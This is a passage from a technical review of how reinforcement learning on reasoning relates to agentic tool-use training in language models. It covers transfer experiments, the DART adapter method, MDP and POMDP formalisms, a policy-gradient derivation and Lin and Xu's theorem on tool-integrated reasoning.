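Supervised training on maths solutions damaged tool use far more than RL did, lowering Qwen's ToolUse score to 4.1% and Gemma's to 9.3%. If a model can no longer call tools after supervised training on reasoning traces, the training method may therefore be the cause, and reasoning RL would not necessarily have the same effect.

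#### Why the same training can help one model and hurt another

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating choosing a strategy from carrying it out. In their account, RL makes some strategies more likely on the training problems, and this preference spreads to new problems that the model represents similarly. Only the strategies with the most support from training survive.

Call the surviving strategies *S* and the strategies that would work on the new problem *M*. In the limiting case that the theory covers, the probability of choosing a working strategy after RL is

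P(working strategy) = π₀(*S* ∩ *M*) / π₀(*S*),

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to those strategies. RL removes everything outside *S* and keeps the original proportions among the rest.

Suppose a user asks for today's exchange rate, which the model can only get by calling a tool. The original model answers from memory 50% of the time, calls a tool 30% of the time and tries to work out the answer step by step 20% of the time.

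- If maths training preserves the tool call and step-by-step work, the chance of calling the tool rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60%.
- If it preserves only step-by-step work, the chance falls to zero.

The same maths problems can therefore help one model and hurt another, depending on which strategies each model treats as similar. The theory makes strong simplifications, such as assuming that the model's internal representation of each problem is fixed. It also allows either outcome, so it explains the Qwen and Gemma results but doesn't predict which model would improve.

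The models' written solutions provide some evidence for the general picture. The researchers collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after maths RL, and grouped them by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that did not appear among the 16 earlier answers to the same question.

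### From tool use to reasoning

#### rStar2-Agent: maths RL with Python

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft model that learned to solve maths problems by writing Python as it reasoned. The researchers started from Qwen3-14B-Base, the same model the maths studies used. They first used supervised training, without long reasoning traces, to teach it to follow instructions and call functions. They then ran 510 steps of RL on up to 42,000 maths problems with whole-number answers.

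The RL method, GRPO-RoC, also selects for clean tool use. For each problem, the model makes 32 attempts and the training program keeps 16. The program picks wrong attempts at random, but among correct attempts it favours those with few tool errors and formatting problems. Without this selection, about 10% of the tool calls in correct attempts still contained errors after long training, because a reward for the final answer does not penalise tool errors.

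| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 80.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.1% | 60.9% |
| BFCL | 63.1% | 60.8% |
| IFEval | 83.7% | 83.4% |

The gain of almost 19 points on GPQA-Diamond came without any science problems in the RL data, which shows that RL with a tool can improve reasoning outside the training subject. The tool may not have caused the gain, because Huan and colleagues trained the same base model on maths in text alone, and its GPQA-Diamond score rose by 15 points from almost the same level.

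The remaining difference of about 4 points is hard to interpret because the two projects used different problems and amounts of training, and Shang and colleagues let their model run Python during the GPQA-Diamond test. A model that had learned to write better programs could use them for calculations in physics and chemistry, even if its reasoning in text had not improved.

rStar2-Agent's BFCL score fell by 2 points, even though the model had just practised thousands of tool calls. The format of those calls probably didn't cause the drop, because rStar2-Agent used the general function-call format that many commercial models use, whereas ReTool put code between special tags. The model had learned most of what BFCL measures from 165,000 supervised examples, and solving maths with one familiar tool gave it little practice in choosing among many unfamiliar ones.

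Yandex's model followed a similar pattern. It had supervised training on agent examples, and the reasoning stage barely affected its BFCL score. BFCL may therefore be a poor measure of transfer between reasoning and agent work, because it mainly tests whether a model can select functions and fill in their arguments, which supervised examples can teach without much training. rStar2-Agent's published tests do not include software repair, where Yandex saw its largest gain.

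#### Does skill with a tool carry over to new subjects?

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also trained models on maths with a Python tool. They rewarded the models separately for correct answers and for properly formatted tool calls. They then tested the models on science questions, university-level theorems and WebInstruct, a collection of questions from many subjects.

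| Model and condition | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, text only | 32.4% | 41.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, given Python without RL | 28.5% | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| 7B model after maths RL with Python | 35.6% | 50.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, text only | 38.6% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, given Python without RL | 35.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% |
| 32B model after maths RL with Python | 46.4% | 57.4% | 82.3% |

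Giving Python to the untrained models lowered all their scores. After RL on maths alone, the models scored higher with Python than the untrained models had without it, on all three tests and at both sizes. On WebInstruct, the trained 7B model also used more rounds of interaction and fewer tokens, including in subjects far from maths, such as philosophy and biology.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to use a tool regardless of subject. That is plausible, since RL enabled the models to use a tool that had previously hindered them. But the comparison, like rStar2-Agent's, lacks a version trained with the same maths RL but without Python. The trained models also started from base versions, while the untrained comparison models had already learned to follow instructions.

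All three tests consist of questions with a single answer. The results show that tool-integrated reasoning can transfer from maths to other subjects, which is a smaller step than transferring to agent work. A model can use Python well on a chemistry question without having to navigate a website or recover from a bad change to a program.

#### Training on agent decisions

In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on agent data and then tested its reasoning. They used records of experts completing household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. At each step of a record, they had the untrained model propose its own action. They then showed the model its action and the expert's in random order and asked which was better.

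The model could reason at length before choosing an action, but it earned no points for the reasoning itself. It earned 1 point for picking the expert's action and 0.1 for picking a different allowed action, and lost 0.5 if it left out the required tags.

After this training on household tasks alone, Qwen3-8B scored 53.4% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 51.5% for the original model when prompted to reason. This gain is small, about four questions out of 198. The trained model also averaged 87.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, which was the highest average of the tested models.

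The result is weaker evidence about agent RL than it first appears, because the model took no actions during this stage. Although the subject matter came from agent work, the training had the form of reasoning RL. Each episode had one prompt, one reasoning trace, one answer and one automatic check, as in R1's training on maths.

The study also tested more ordinary agent training, in which the model first imitated the experts' actions and then acted in the simulated home with RL. Imitation lowered its GPQA-Diamond score to 44.6%. RL then brought the score back to roughly its original level, so practice at acting seems to have repaired most of the damage that imitation did to general reasoning.

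When Liu and colleagues put the comparison exercise before imitation learning and RL, scores also improved on all three agent benchmarks they used.

| Model and benchmark | Imitation, then RL | Comparing actions first, then imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, familiar ALFWorld tasks | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop (online shopping) | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 30.5 | 34.6 |
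| Olmo-3-7B, ScienceWorld | 12.4 | 21.7 |

Extra training time does not explain these gains. A second round of ordinary RL lowered Qwen's score on every benchmark, including a drop from 30.5 to 20.1 on ScienceWorld. The written reasoning also seems to matter on the harder tasks. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason from the comparison stage, the final ScienceWorld score was 28.1, lower than with no comparison stage. But on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the version without reasoning did slightly better.

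This is some of the clearest evidence that reasoning RL can help an agent, at least when the model is trained to reason about the decisions it will later have to make. The maths studies tested whether training carried over between much less similar tasks, from equations to tool calls, and their results were inconsistent.

### Do the two skills compete within one model?

In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning and tool use compete when a model learns them together, whereas transfer experiments train one skill and test another. They trained agents to answer factual questions with a search engine and to answer database questions by writing SQL queries. Each agent could take at most four actions per question.

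They divided each trajectory by its tags, counting the words inside a search or database query as tool use and the rest of the model's text as reasoning. They could then train on one kind of token and leave the other out of the update, as loss masking does with tool results.

#### Six versions of one model

The method, Capability Effect Attribution, compares six versions of a model.

| Version | What writes the reasoning | What writes the tool calls |
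|---|---|---|
| Base | Original model | Original model |
| Reasoning-trained | Model trained on reasoning tokens only | The same model |
| Tool-trained | Model trained on tool tokens only | The same model |
| Unified | Model trained on both | The same model |
| Reasoning hybrid | Reasoning-trained model | Original model |
| Tool hybrid | Original model | Tool-trained model |

The researchers had each version answer each question 50 times and recorded its success rate *s*. They converted this to log-odds, *L* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is zero at 50% and rises without limit as *s* approaches 100%. They then solved six equations for six unknowns: one effect each for the base model, tool use and reasoning, and one for each pair of these.

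The important unknown is the *interaction coefficient* for reasoning and tool use. Solving the equations gives

λ = *L*(unified) − *L*(reasoning-trained) − *L*(tool-trained) + *L*(base).

The two hybrids cancel out of this formula and affect only the other coefficients. λ is positive when training both skills together produces a larger gain than the sum of the separate gains, and negative when it produces a smaller one.

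Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the tool-trained model 50% and the reasoning-trained model 60%. Adding the separate gains in log-odds predicts 86% for the unified model. If it actually scores 75%, λ is negative (−0.69), even though the unified model is better than either specialist.

Li and colleagues found a negative coefficient on most questions, across several question sets and two model families. They call this interference. But as the example shows, a negative coefficient can also mean that two helpful skills overlap. If either good reasoning or a good search query would be enough to answer a question, having both adds little.

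The results fit that reading at least partly. The negative coefficients were concentrated on questions that the models usually answered correctly, where there is least room to improve. Measuring success with 50 answers makes this worse. If the base model scores 20% and each specialist 90%, the formula predicts 99.7% for the unified model, a rate that no sample of 50 can confirm. The researchers smoothed the success rates to avoid infinite log-odds. If they did so by adding half a right answer and half a wrong one to each count, a unified model that answered all 50 correctly would still get a coefficient of about −1.

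#### Gradients at right angles

To explain the interference, the researchers compared gradients, the directions in which a small change to the model's weights would raise the reward fastest. They calculated one gradient from the reasoning tokens and another from the tool tokens in the same trajectory, then measured the angle between them. The two gradients were almost at right angles, whereas gradients from the same kind of token in different trajectories pointed in similar directions.

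Li and colleagues argue that adding the two gradients produces a compromise that suits neither skill. But orthogonal gradients are not opposed. Call them *g*ᵣ for reasoning and *g*ₜ for tools. If the update moves the weights by a small amount η in the direction *g*ᵣ + *g*ₜ, the improvement that comes through reasoning is approximately

η *g*ᵣ · (*g*ᵣ + *g*ₜ) = η(|*g*ᵣ|² + *g*ᵣ · *g*ₜ).

The last term measures the effect of the tool update on reasoning. It is negative when the gradients are opposed and zero when they are orthogonal, in which case a small tool update has almost no effect on reasoning.

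Both gradients come from the same reward, for a correct final answer. Their sum is the direction that raises this reward fastest for a small step, so calling it a poor compromise is odd. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are also almost always close to orthogonal. The angle shows that the two kinds of token depend on the weights in different ways, but any harm would have to come from something else, such as larger steps or the combined effect of many updates.

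#### DART: separate weights for each skill

The stronger evidence that reasoning and tool use compete comes from the proposed remedy, Disentangled Action-Reasoning Tuning (DART). It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of trainable weights called LoRA adapters, one for reasoning tokens and one for tool tokens. Each type of token uses and updates only its own adapter. The system switches to the tool adapter when the model writes the tag that opens a search, and switches back when the query ends.

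The main comparison is with Search-R1, an established method that trains all the weights on both kinds of token. The scores below are averages over the four question sets on which the researchers tested all six models.

| Model | Search-R1 | DART | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 34.1% | 43.1% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | 42.4% | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 35.2% | 43.6% | 8.4 |
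| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.7% | 43.8% | 4.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.9% | 47.3% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 48.0% | 49.7% | 1.7 |

On database questions, DART raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 71.6% to 73.1%. Two separate models, one for reasoning and one for tool calls, also averaged 73.1%.

A single adapter with the same total rank, a measure of its capacity, performed about as well as Search-R1, so the benefit does not come simply from using adapters. DART also did better when the researchers gave both systems identical search results, so its advantage includes better reasoning as well as better searches. These results are reasonable evidence that small models learn the two skills better with separate weights.

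The gain shrinks in the larger models, however. At 14 billion parameters, DART still led on all four question sets, but its average lead of 1.7 points was not much larger than the variation between repeated runs on some of them. The largest gains may also be partly due to weak baselines. With Search-R1, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 39.5% on one question set where the 3-billion-parameter model had scored 44.0%, which suggests that the larger model's training went badly. The largest model in the experiments had 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek trained both skills into a version of V4 with 1.6 trillion.

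The tasks are also narrow. Search questions and database queries need only a few short tool calls, whereas a software agent may make hundreds. Its reasoning may also be hard to separate from its tool use, because much of the thinking in a programming task goes into the code, which DART would assign to the tool adapter.

DART also leaves open whether the line between reasoning and tool use is the best place to divide the weights. The researchers compared this division with a single adapter, a method that mixes several adapters, and two separate models. They could also have tested other divisions, such as one adapter for each half of an episode, or one for planning and one for final answers. If one of these helped just as much, the benefit would come from specialisation in general.

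Even if the competition is real, it does not separate reasoning training from agent training, because the reasoning and tool-use tokens came from the same agent episodes and received the same reward. "Reasoning" meant the text an agent wrote around its searches, and ReTool's maths episodes contain the same mixture of text and tool calls. The experiment separates two skills that agent RL trains together, and it provides no evidence about the effect of adding text-only maths problems to the training mixture.

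Researchers could train one adapter on text-only maths episodes and another on agent episodes, then compare the result with joint training and with a different split of the same data. This would test for the conflict that led Intern-S2-Preview's developers to train separate experts.

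## Does the mathematics of reinforcement learning separate the two kinds of training?

Researchers use transfer experiments to look for a line between reasoning and agent training in what models learn. They can also write each kind of training as a mathematical problem and compare the two. In the best-known attempt, a survey of agentic RL, Zhang and colleagues define conventional training as a single decision and agent training as a series of decisions in a world the model sees only in part.

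The two kinds of training do differ, but less than their definitions imply. The number of decisions depends on what counts as a decision, and the formula for updating the model is the same in both cases. The remaining difference is that a tool can add information to an episode that the model could not have worked out for itself.

### The one-step problem and the POMDP

RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). A decision-maker in some state takes an action, may receive a reward, and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker sees only an observation, which may leave out much of the state.

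Zhang and colleagues write conventional RL for language models as ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, *T* = 1, γ = 1⟩ and agentic RL as ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, γ, *O*⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | Conventional RL | Agentic RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | Possible states | One prompt, *s*₀ | A world whose state *s*ₜ changes |
| *O* | What the model observes | The whole prompt | Part of the state, *o*ₜ = *O*(*s*ₜ) |
| *A* | Possible actions | Text | Text, tool calls and other operations |
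| *P* | How actions change the state | The response ends the episode, with certainty | The next state follows a probability *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ \| *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) |
| *R* | Reward | One score, *r*(*a*) | A score for the task, and possibly others for progress |
| *T* | Number of steps | 1 | More than 1 |
| γ | Discount on later rewards | 1 (none) | Between 0 and 1 |

Conventional training maximises the average score of a response, E[*r*(*a*)], while agent training maximises the average total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted, E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)].

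When a text-only model answers the question about primes below 1,000, its working and answer together are one action. A model with a code tool takes two steps, because the program is one action and the final answer is another.

Agent training does not need every feature in the table. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) and *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) both describe agents that receive a single reward when the episode ends, as R1 did on maths problems. Rewards for progress and discounting are therefore poor ways to recognise agent training. The argument for separating the two kinds of training has to rest on the number of steps, the hidden state and how states change.

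### Where the survey puts reasoning models

The conventional column in the survey's table is headed "Traditional PBRFT" (preference-based reinforcement fine-tuning), which means training a model towards responses that people prefer. The table has no column for reasoning RL, but Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's rule-based checker as an example of the reward in the conventional column. R1's training on maths also fits the rest of that column, with one prompt, one response and one score. R1 therefore belongs with conventional RL under the formal definition.

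The survey's scope rules also seem to separate the two kinds of training. They exclude RL that improves "pure LLM performance on static benchmarks", apart from occasional mentions. But the survey treats reasoning as one of an agent's core abilities and gives o1, o3 and R1 as leading examples. Its section on code agents starts with models that write a function in one go. Its section on mathematical agents includes text-only methods, such as one that uses no answer key and rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts.

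This is more than an occasional mention, so the survey's coverage does not match the definition, although its scope rules do. The definition sorts training by the structure of an episode, while the chapters sort it by skill and subject. The mismatch does not refute the definition, since a survey can reasonably include background material. But it does mean that readers cannot tell whether R1 had agent training by checking whether the survey discusses it.

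### One action or thousands

The value *T* = 1 comes from treating a whole response as one action. *CPGD* (2025) explains that researchers also use a description in which each token is an action. A trace of 3,000 tokens then has 3,000 steps. *From r to Q* (2024) uses both descriptions for the same training. It calls the whole-response description a *contextual bandit*, the standard name for a problem in which the decision-maker sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward.

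Agents' episodes can be divided in the same ways. ReTool's solution to the problem about the four-digit number *N* has three steps if each program counts as one action and the final answer as another, and many more if each token counts as an action. *ArCHer* (2024) gives a method for converting a description of an agent whose actions are whole utterances into an equivalent one whose actions are tokens. The policy stays the same, and the rewards still arrive at the ends of utterances. *Let It Flow* (2025) uses a unit between the token and the full trajectory, the "interaction chunk", because most tokens have no effect outside the model and a full trajectory often contains several rounds of decisions.

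The choice of unit affects the objective only if there is a discount. At γ = 0.99 per step, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.98 after two steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000. Without a discount, it is worth 1 in both cases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the example of two correct answers, one of 300 tokens and one of 300,000, that count equally when there is no discount.

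A defender of the survey's line can answer that the turn is a less arbitrary unit than the others. *CAPO* (2026) points out that the environment moves forward once per complete action, however many tokens the model writes to produce it. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that when turns are the unit, single-turn tasks become contextual bandits and multi-turn tasks become ordinary MDPs. If we count turns, R1 took one step on a maths problem and ReTool took three.

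This is a good answer, but the number of steps still depends on the interface between the model and its tools. In *ProgAgent*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained models with two interfaces. In one, the model calls tools directly and reads each result. In the other, it writes programs that call the tools, store the results in variables and print only what the model needs to see. An agent that has to update 50 database records and then report back could take 51 steps with direct calls. If it writes a program with a loop, it needs only two steps to make the same changes and report back. The survey's definition allows for this because it lets a single action consist of a sequence of simpler ones.

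An agent could write one program that edits the database and then stop without reading any output. It would have *T* = 1, the same as R1 writing a solution to a programming competition problem. The number of turns measures how often the model receives output from the environment, but it is a poor measure of how much the model can do to that environment.

Counting turns also separates training without tools from training with them. A model that uses a tool for one short calculation during a maths problem has *T* = 2, so it falls on the same side as an agent that spends hours repairing software. Much of what researchers call reasoning training now uses tools, so it falls on that side too.

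### Deriving the update when a tool writes part of the text

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the update formula from the general objective, and the result covers both reasoning training and agent training. One might expect different formulas if the two were different mathematical problems.

Call the model's weights θ and a complete trajectory τ. Training tries to maximise the average reward,

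*J*(θ) = Σ *p*_θ(τ) *R*(τ),

where the sum covers every possible trajectory and *p*_θ(τ) is the probability of each. The derivation has four steps.

1. **Split the trajectory's probability into its parts.** Write *h*ₜ for everything the model has seen before turn *t*, *a*ₜ for what it writes, and *o*ₜ₊₁ for what the environment returns. Then *p*_θ(τ) is the probability of the question, ρ(*h*₀), multiplied by π_θ(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) for each of the model's turns and *P*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) for each of the environment's.
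2. **Take the gradient.** Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights. Nobody can add up every possible trajectory, but the identity ∇*p* = *p* ∇ln *p* turns the sum into an average that a training program can estimate from samples: ∇*J* = E[*R*(τ) ∇ln *p*_θ(τ)].
3. **Turn the product into a sum.** The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so ∇ln *p*_θ(τ) = ∇ln ρ + Σ ∇ln π_θ + Σ ∇ln *P*.
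4. **Drop the terms that do not depend on the weights.** Changing the weights does not change which question the system picks or how a tool responds to a given request. The first and third terms are therefore zero.

This leaves

∇*J* = E[*R*(τ) Σ ∇ln π_θ(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)].

In text-only training, the next state is certain once the model has written a token, so *P* = 1 and ln *P* = 0. With a live search engine, *P* might be 0.5 or 0.01, but its gradient is still zero. The hidden state in a POMDP makes no difference either. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models the environment's response as depending on the visible history and the latest action, as in step 1, so the hidden state does not appear in the formula.

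#### Example: one search and one answer

Suppose a user asks when a museum closes today. The model writes a search query, the search engine returns a page with the opening hours, and the model answers correctly. For simplicity, each piece counts as a single choice.

| Part of the trajectory | Probability | Do the weights affect it? | Gradient of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training system picks this question | 0.001 | No | 0 |
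| The model writes this query | 0.4 | Yes | 0.6 |
| The search engine returns this page | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| The model gives this answer | 0.9 | Yes | 0.1 |

The trajectory's probability is 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.00018. The last column shows how fast the logarithm of each option's probability grows as training raises the model's raw score for the option it chose. With the usual way of turning raw scores into probabilities, this rate is 1 minus the probability.

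If the attempt has an advantage of +0.75, the update raises the query's raw score in proportion to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the answer's in proportion to 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The page contributes nothing to the update. If the search engine returned that page only 1% of the time, this trajectory would appear less often in training, but the update from it would be the same.

If a text-only model instead wrote the same opening hours from memory, with a probability of 0.05, those words would add 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71 to the update. The formula treats the same words differently in the two cases only because the model generated them in one and not in the other.

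#### What the mask removes

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including a tool's output. A training program written for text-only problems would calculate that probability and try to raise or lower it, as it does for the model's own text. But the probability the model assigns to a page differs from the probability that a search engine returns that page, and neither appears in the final formula. Loss masking therefore removes a term that such a program would add but that the derivation never included. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* states that tool results "enter the context but receive no probability".

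*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the reinforcement learning objective for a model with a set of tools. If the set is empty, the formula becomes the ordinary objective for text generation.

The derivation requires the environment to behave independently of the weights in training. SSRL, a method Zhang and colleagues describe, does not clearly meet this condition, because the model searches its own knowledge during training. The trained model can later use a real search engine. No outside text enters the training episodes, so they count as text-only under the formula, yet the survey reasonably lists SSRL among methods for training search agents.

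### Theoretical guarantees that change with the number of turns

An algorithm may work better on one kind of task than the other, even when both share an objective. Hu and colleagues examined when common RL algorithms are guaranteed to improve the policy and reach the best one.

| Algorithm and its unit | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, tokens | Guaranteed, with a perfect critic | Guaranteed, with a perfect critic |
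| GRPO, tokens | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| RLOO, whole turns | Guaranteed, without a discount | Not guaranteed |
| GSPO, whole turns | Guaranteed, without dividing by the spread of rewards | Not guaranteed |

Like GRPO, RLOO and GSPO compare attempts at the same question instead of using a critic. This comparison is one source of trouble, because it can misstate how much a later step contributed. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time overall, but 90% of the time once a search has found the right page. GRPO, without its division by the standard deviation, gives the final answer in a correct attempt an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. Measured from the point after the search, the answer's advantage is only 1 − 0.90 = +0.10. When one turn is treated as one action, the model decides only at the starting point, so this gap cannot arise.

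The table is the best formal evidence that multi-turn training differs, but it does not show that reasoning was simple before models used tools. Token-level GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, lacks the guarantee even for one turn. The same gap appears in a text-only trace when the model finds the key step of a proof and its chance of success jumps. The RLOO entry also depends partly on the claim that a discount is hard to avoid over several turns, but agents that receive a single score at the end can be trained without a discount.

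A task with more than one turn does let the designer of an algorithm choose the order in which to update the turns. Hu and colleagues treat each turn as a separate decision-maker and update the last turn first, then work backward, so that each turn adapts to later turns that have already improved. On two tests of app use and function calling, their method scored 43.3% to 54.6% higher than existing algorithms in relative terms for one 14-billion-parameter model, and 24.1% to 41.9% higher for another.

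*Turn-PPO* (2025) identifies a related problem for critics. The model writes one token at a time, but a tool result adds a whole block of text at once, which makes the critic's predictions noisier. Both problems concern how accurately an algorithm estimates the gradient, and neither changes the form derived above.

### What a tool result adds

The strongest argument for a line between reasoning training and agent training is based on the shared formula's average over trajectories. The environment's probabilities drop out of the update for any one trajectory, but they still affect which trajectories occur. Two training runs can therefore use the same formula and give the model very different experience.

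*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes the transitions in text generation as "deterministic and known". Once the model has picked a token, the next state is fixed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes all the randomness to the model's choice of tokens.

An environment's transitions can be deterministic without being known to the agent. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats text adventure games as POMDPs but assumes that their transitions are deterministic. Going south from a given room always leads to the same garden, but a player without a map cannot know that before going. Agent training therefore does not require random transitions, although the survey includes them in its definition.

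| What supplies the next piece of text | Same result every time? | Could the model work it out beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own next token | Yes, once chosen | Yes |
| A calculator | Yes | Yes, with enough working |
| A text game with a hidden map | Yes | No |
| A live web search | Not always | Often not |

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) uses the top row to argue that token-by-token RL is less sequential than it looks. In text-only training, the state is a list of the model's own past choices. Picking tokens one at a time is then equivalent to picking the whole response at once, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. This argument no longer holds when the model receives a tool result, because the state then includes something the model did not choose.

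How much a query helps depends on what it returns. Suppose a model has to say which of four warehouses has a part in stock today, and all four are equally likely. It can be right at most 25% of the time if it must fix its whole response in advance, but every time if it can query the stock list before answering. More reasoning or text-only training cannot close this gap, because the answer is not in the question and changes from day to day.

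If the model instead has to multiply 37 by 43, it can work out 1,591 in text and be right every time without help. A calculator shortens the work and reduces mistakes, but the question already determines what the calculator will return.

The contrast is sharp only for an ideal reasoner. A model with room for a million tokens cannot reproduce, step by step, a program that checks ten million cases, and it may be as unable to predict the program's output as the day's stock list. Search results can also be predictable. In *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained their agents to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Retrieving the relevant article would give a model a fact it could not have derived, unless it had already memorised the article, in which case it would learn nothing.

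Whether a tool supplies new information therefore depends on the model, the tool and the question. The answer can differ between two episodes in the same training batch, even when both use the same search engine and the same update.

### Lin and Xu's theorem

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that tools let a model do things that text-only RL cannot teach it. They start from a theorem by Wu and colleagues known as the "invisible leash". Under this theorem, RL on a model's own attempts cannot add trajectories to the model's *support*, the set of trajectories to which it gives a probability above zero. A trajectory with zero probability never occurs, so it never earns a reward.

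This limit is weak on its own. A standard language model gives every token some probability, however small, so almost any text is in its support. Lin and Xu therefore use *empirical support*, the set of trajectories whose probability is at least some threshold ε. They prove that for some problems and some value of ε, the text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of the tool-using model's.

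#### The proof and its assumptions

The proof compares one language model with and without a deterministic tool. The tool is a *random oracle*, an idealised function that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input and repeats the same string if the input comes up again. The task requires the string for a particular input. A model with the tool can ask for it. A model without the tool can only guess, and its guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For a successful trajectory *y*,

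*q*_text(*y*) = *p*_tool(*y*) × 2⁻ᵐ.

If *m* = 20 and the tool-using model has a 10% chance of producing *y*, the text-only model's chance is about one in ten million. With a threshold of 0.001, *y* is in the tool-using model's set but not in the text-only model's.

For the text-only model's empirical support to be a subset of the tool-using model's, the tool-using model must also keep every solution the text-only model could produce. The argument for this is that the model can choose not to call the tool. But that only shows that each text-only solution keeps a probability above zero, while the theorem needs the probability not to fall below a threshold, ε. Suppose ε is 0.5%. If RL has taught the model to use Python, the probability of a text-only solution might fall from 1% to 0.1%, which would remove it from the empirical support. The subset claim holds if both models give the same probabilities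 to text without tool calls, but training with tools can change those probabilities.

Wu and colleagues' theorem applies to trajectories with zero probability, so it does not rule out text-only RL raising a trajectory's probability from below ε to above it. Text-only RL cannot do this for the random oracle only because practice on old inputs provides no information about new ones. Practice at ordinary arithmetic, however, can make a model better at sums it has never seen.

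#### The argument from length

A random oracle resembles a live search more than a calculator. Lin and Xu's second theorem covers calculations, and concerns what a model can do within a fixed token limit. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while carrying out the same checks in text takes at least ten million. For any limit, some problem is large enough that the program fits and the written-out calculation does not.

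This result compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so it does not show that the problem cannot be solved in text. A different method may be much shorter. Adding the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one by one would exceed the budget, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the sum in one line. The theorem is most convincing for problems with no known shortcut.

#### The experiment

Lin and Xu also compared versions of Qwen3-8B with and without Python on maths problems, giving each up to 256 attempts. If the tool only helped the model find solutions it could already reach, the version without Python should catch up as the number of attempts grew.

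| Problems solved at least once | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 1 attempt | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024, 256 attempts | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| 512 hard competition problems, 1 attempt | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| 512 hard competition problems, 256 attempts | 82.0% | 68.4% |

On the AIME, the gap narrowed by more than half, though the final difference is only two problems out of 30. On the larger set, it barely narrowed. With 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems in that set were solved by the tool-using version but never by the text-only version, and 1.8% were solved only by the text-only version. That 1.8% makes the subset claim doubtful for trained models.

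The tool-using version led by about 9 percentage points even on problems that did not lend themselves to computation. In one example, the model used Python to test a conjecture on several cases before looking for a proof. However, only the tool-using version is labeled as trained with RL, so the training itself may account for some of the gap.

Lin and Xu informally extend the same reasoning to web search, external memory, unreliable tools and physical environments. If they are right, their mathematics supports a boundary with R1 on one side and both ReTool's maths solver and a web-browsing agent on the other. This boundary separates systems with tools from systems without them, whatever their training, so a model trained only on text would cross it as soon as someone connected a tool that the model could use.

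## Which practical criteria could separate them, and how do they fare on hard cases?

Lin and Xu's boundary applies to finished systems, but a developer who wants to label a training run needs a rule about the run itself. At least six rules are plausible. Under all six, R1-Zero's text-only maths training is reasoning training, and under nearly all of them, training on long software repairs is agent training, but the rules classify most cases in between differently.

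### Six candidate criteria

| Criterion | A training episode counts as agent training if... |
|---|---|
| Any tool | the model can call at least one outside program before it gives its final answer |
| More than one exchange | something outside the model replies to its output, and the model then writes again |
| Outside information | a reply contains something the model could not have worked out from the prompt and its own knowledge, even with unlimited time |
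| Lasting change | the model's actions alter something outside it, and the alteration outlasts the action |
| Long horizon | the model takes at least ten actions |
| Reward for a state of the world | the scorer inspects the environment at the end, instead of marking an answer |

An action here means one complete output the model sends to its environment, such as a tool call or a message. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, as any other would be.

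In proof search, one of the cases below, the model drafts a proof, has a program check each logical step, reads the errors and tries again. *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), another case, trained a model that writes tool calls and then the tools' replies.

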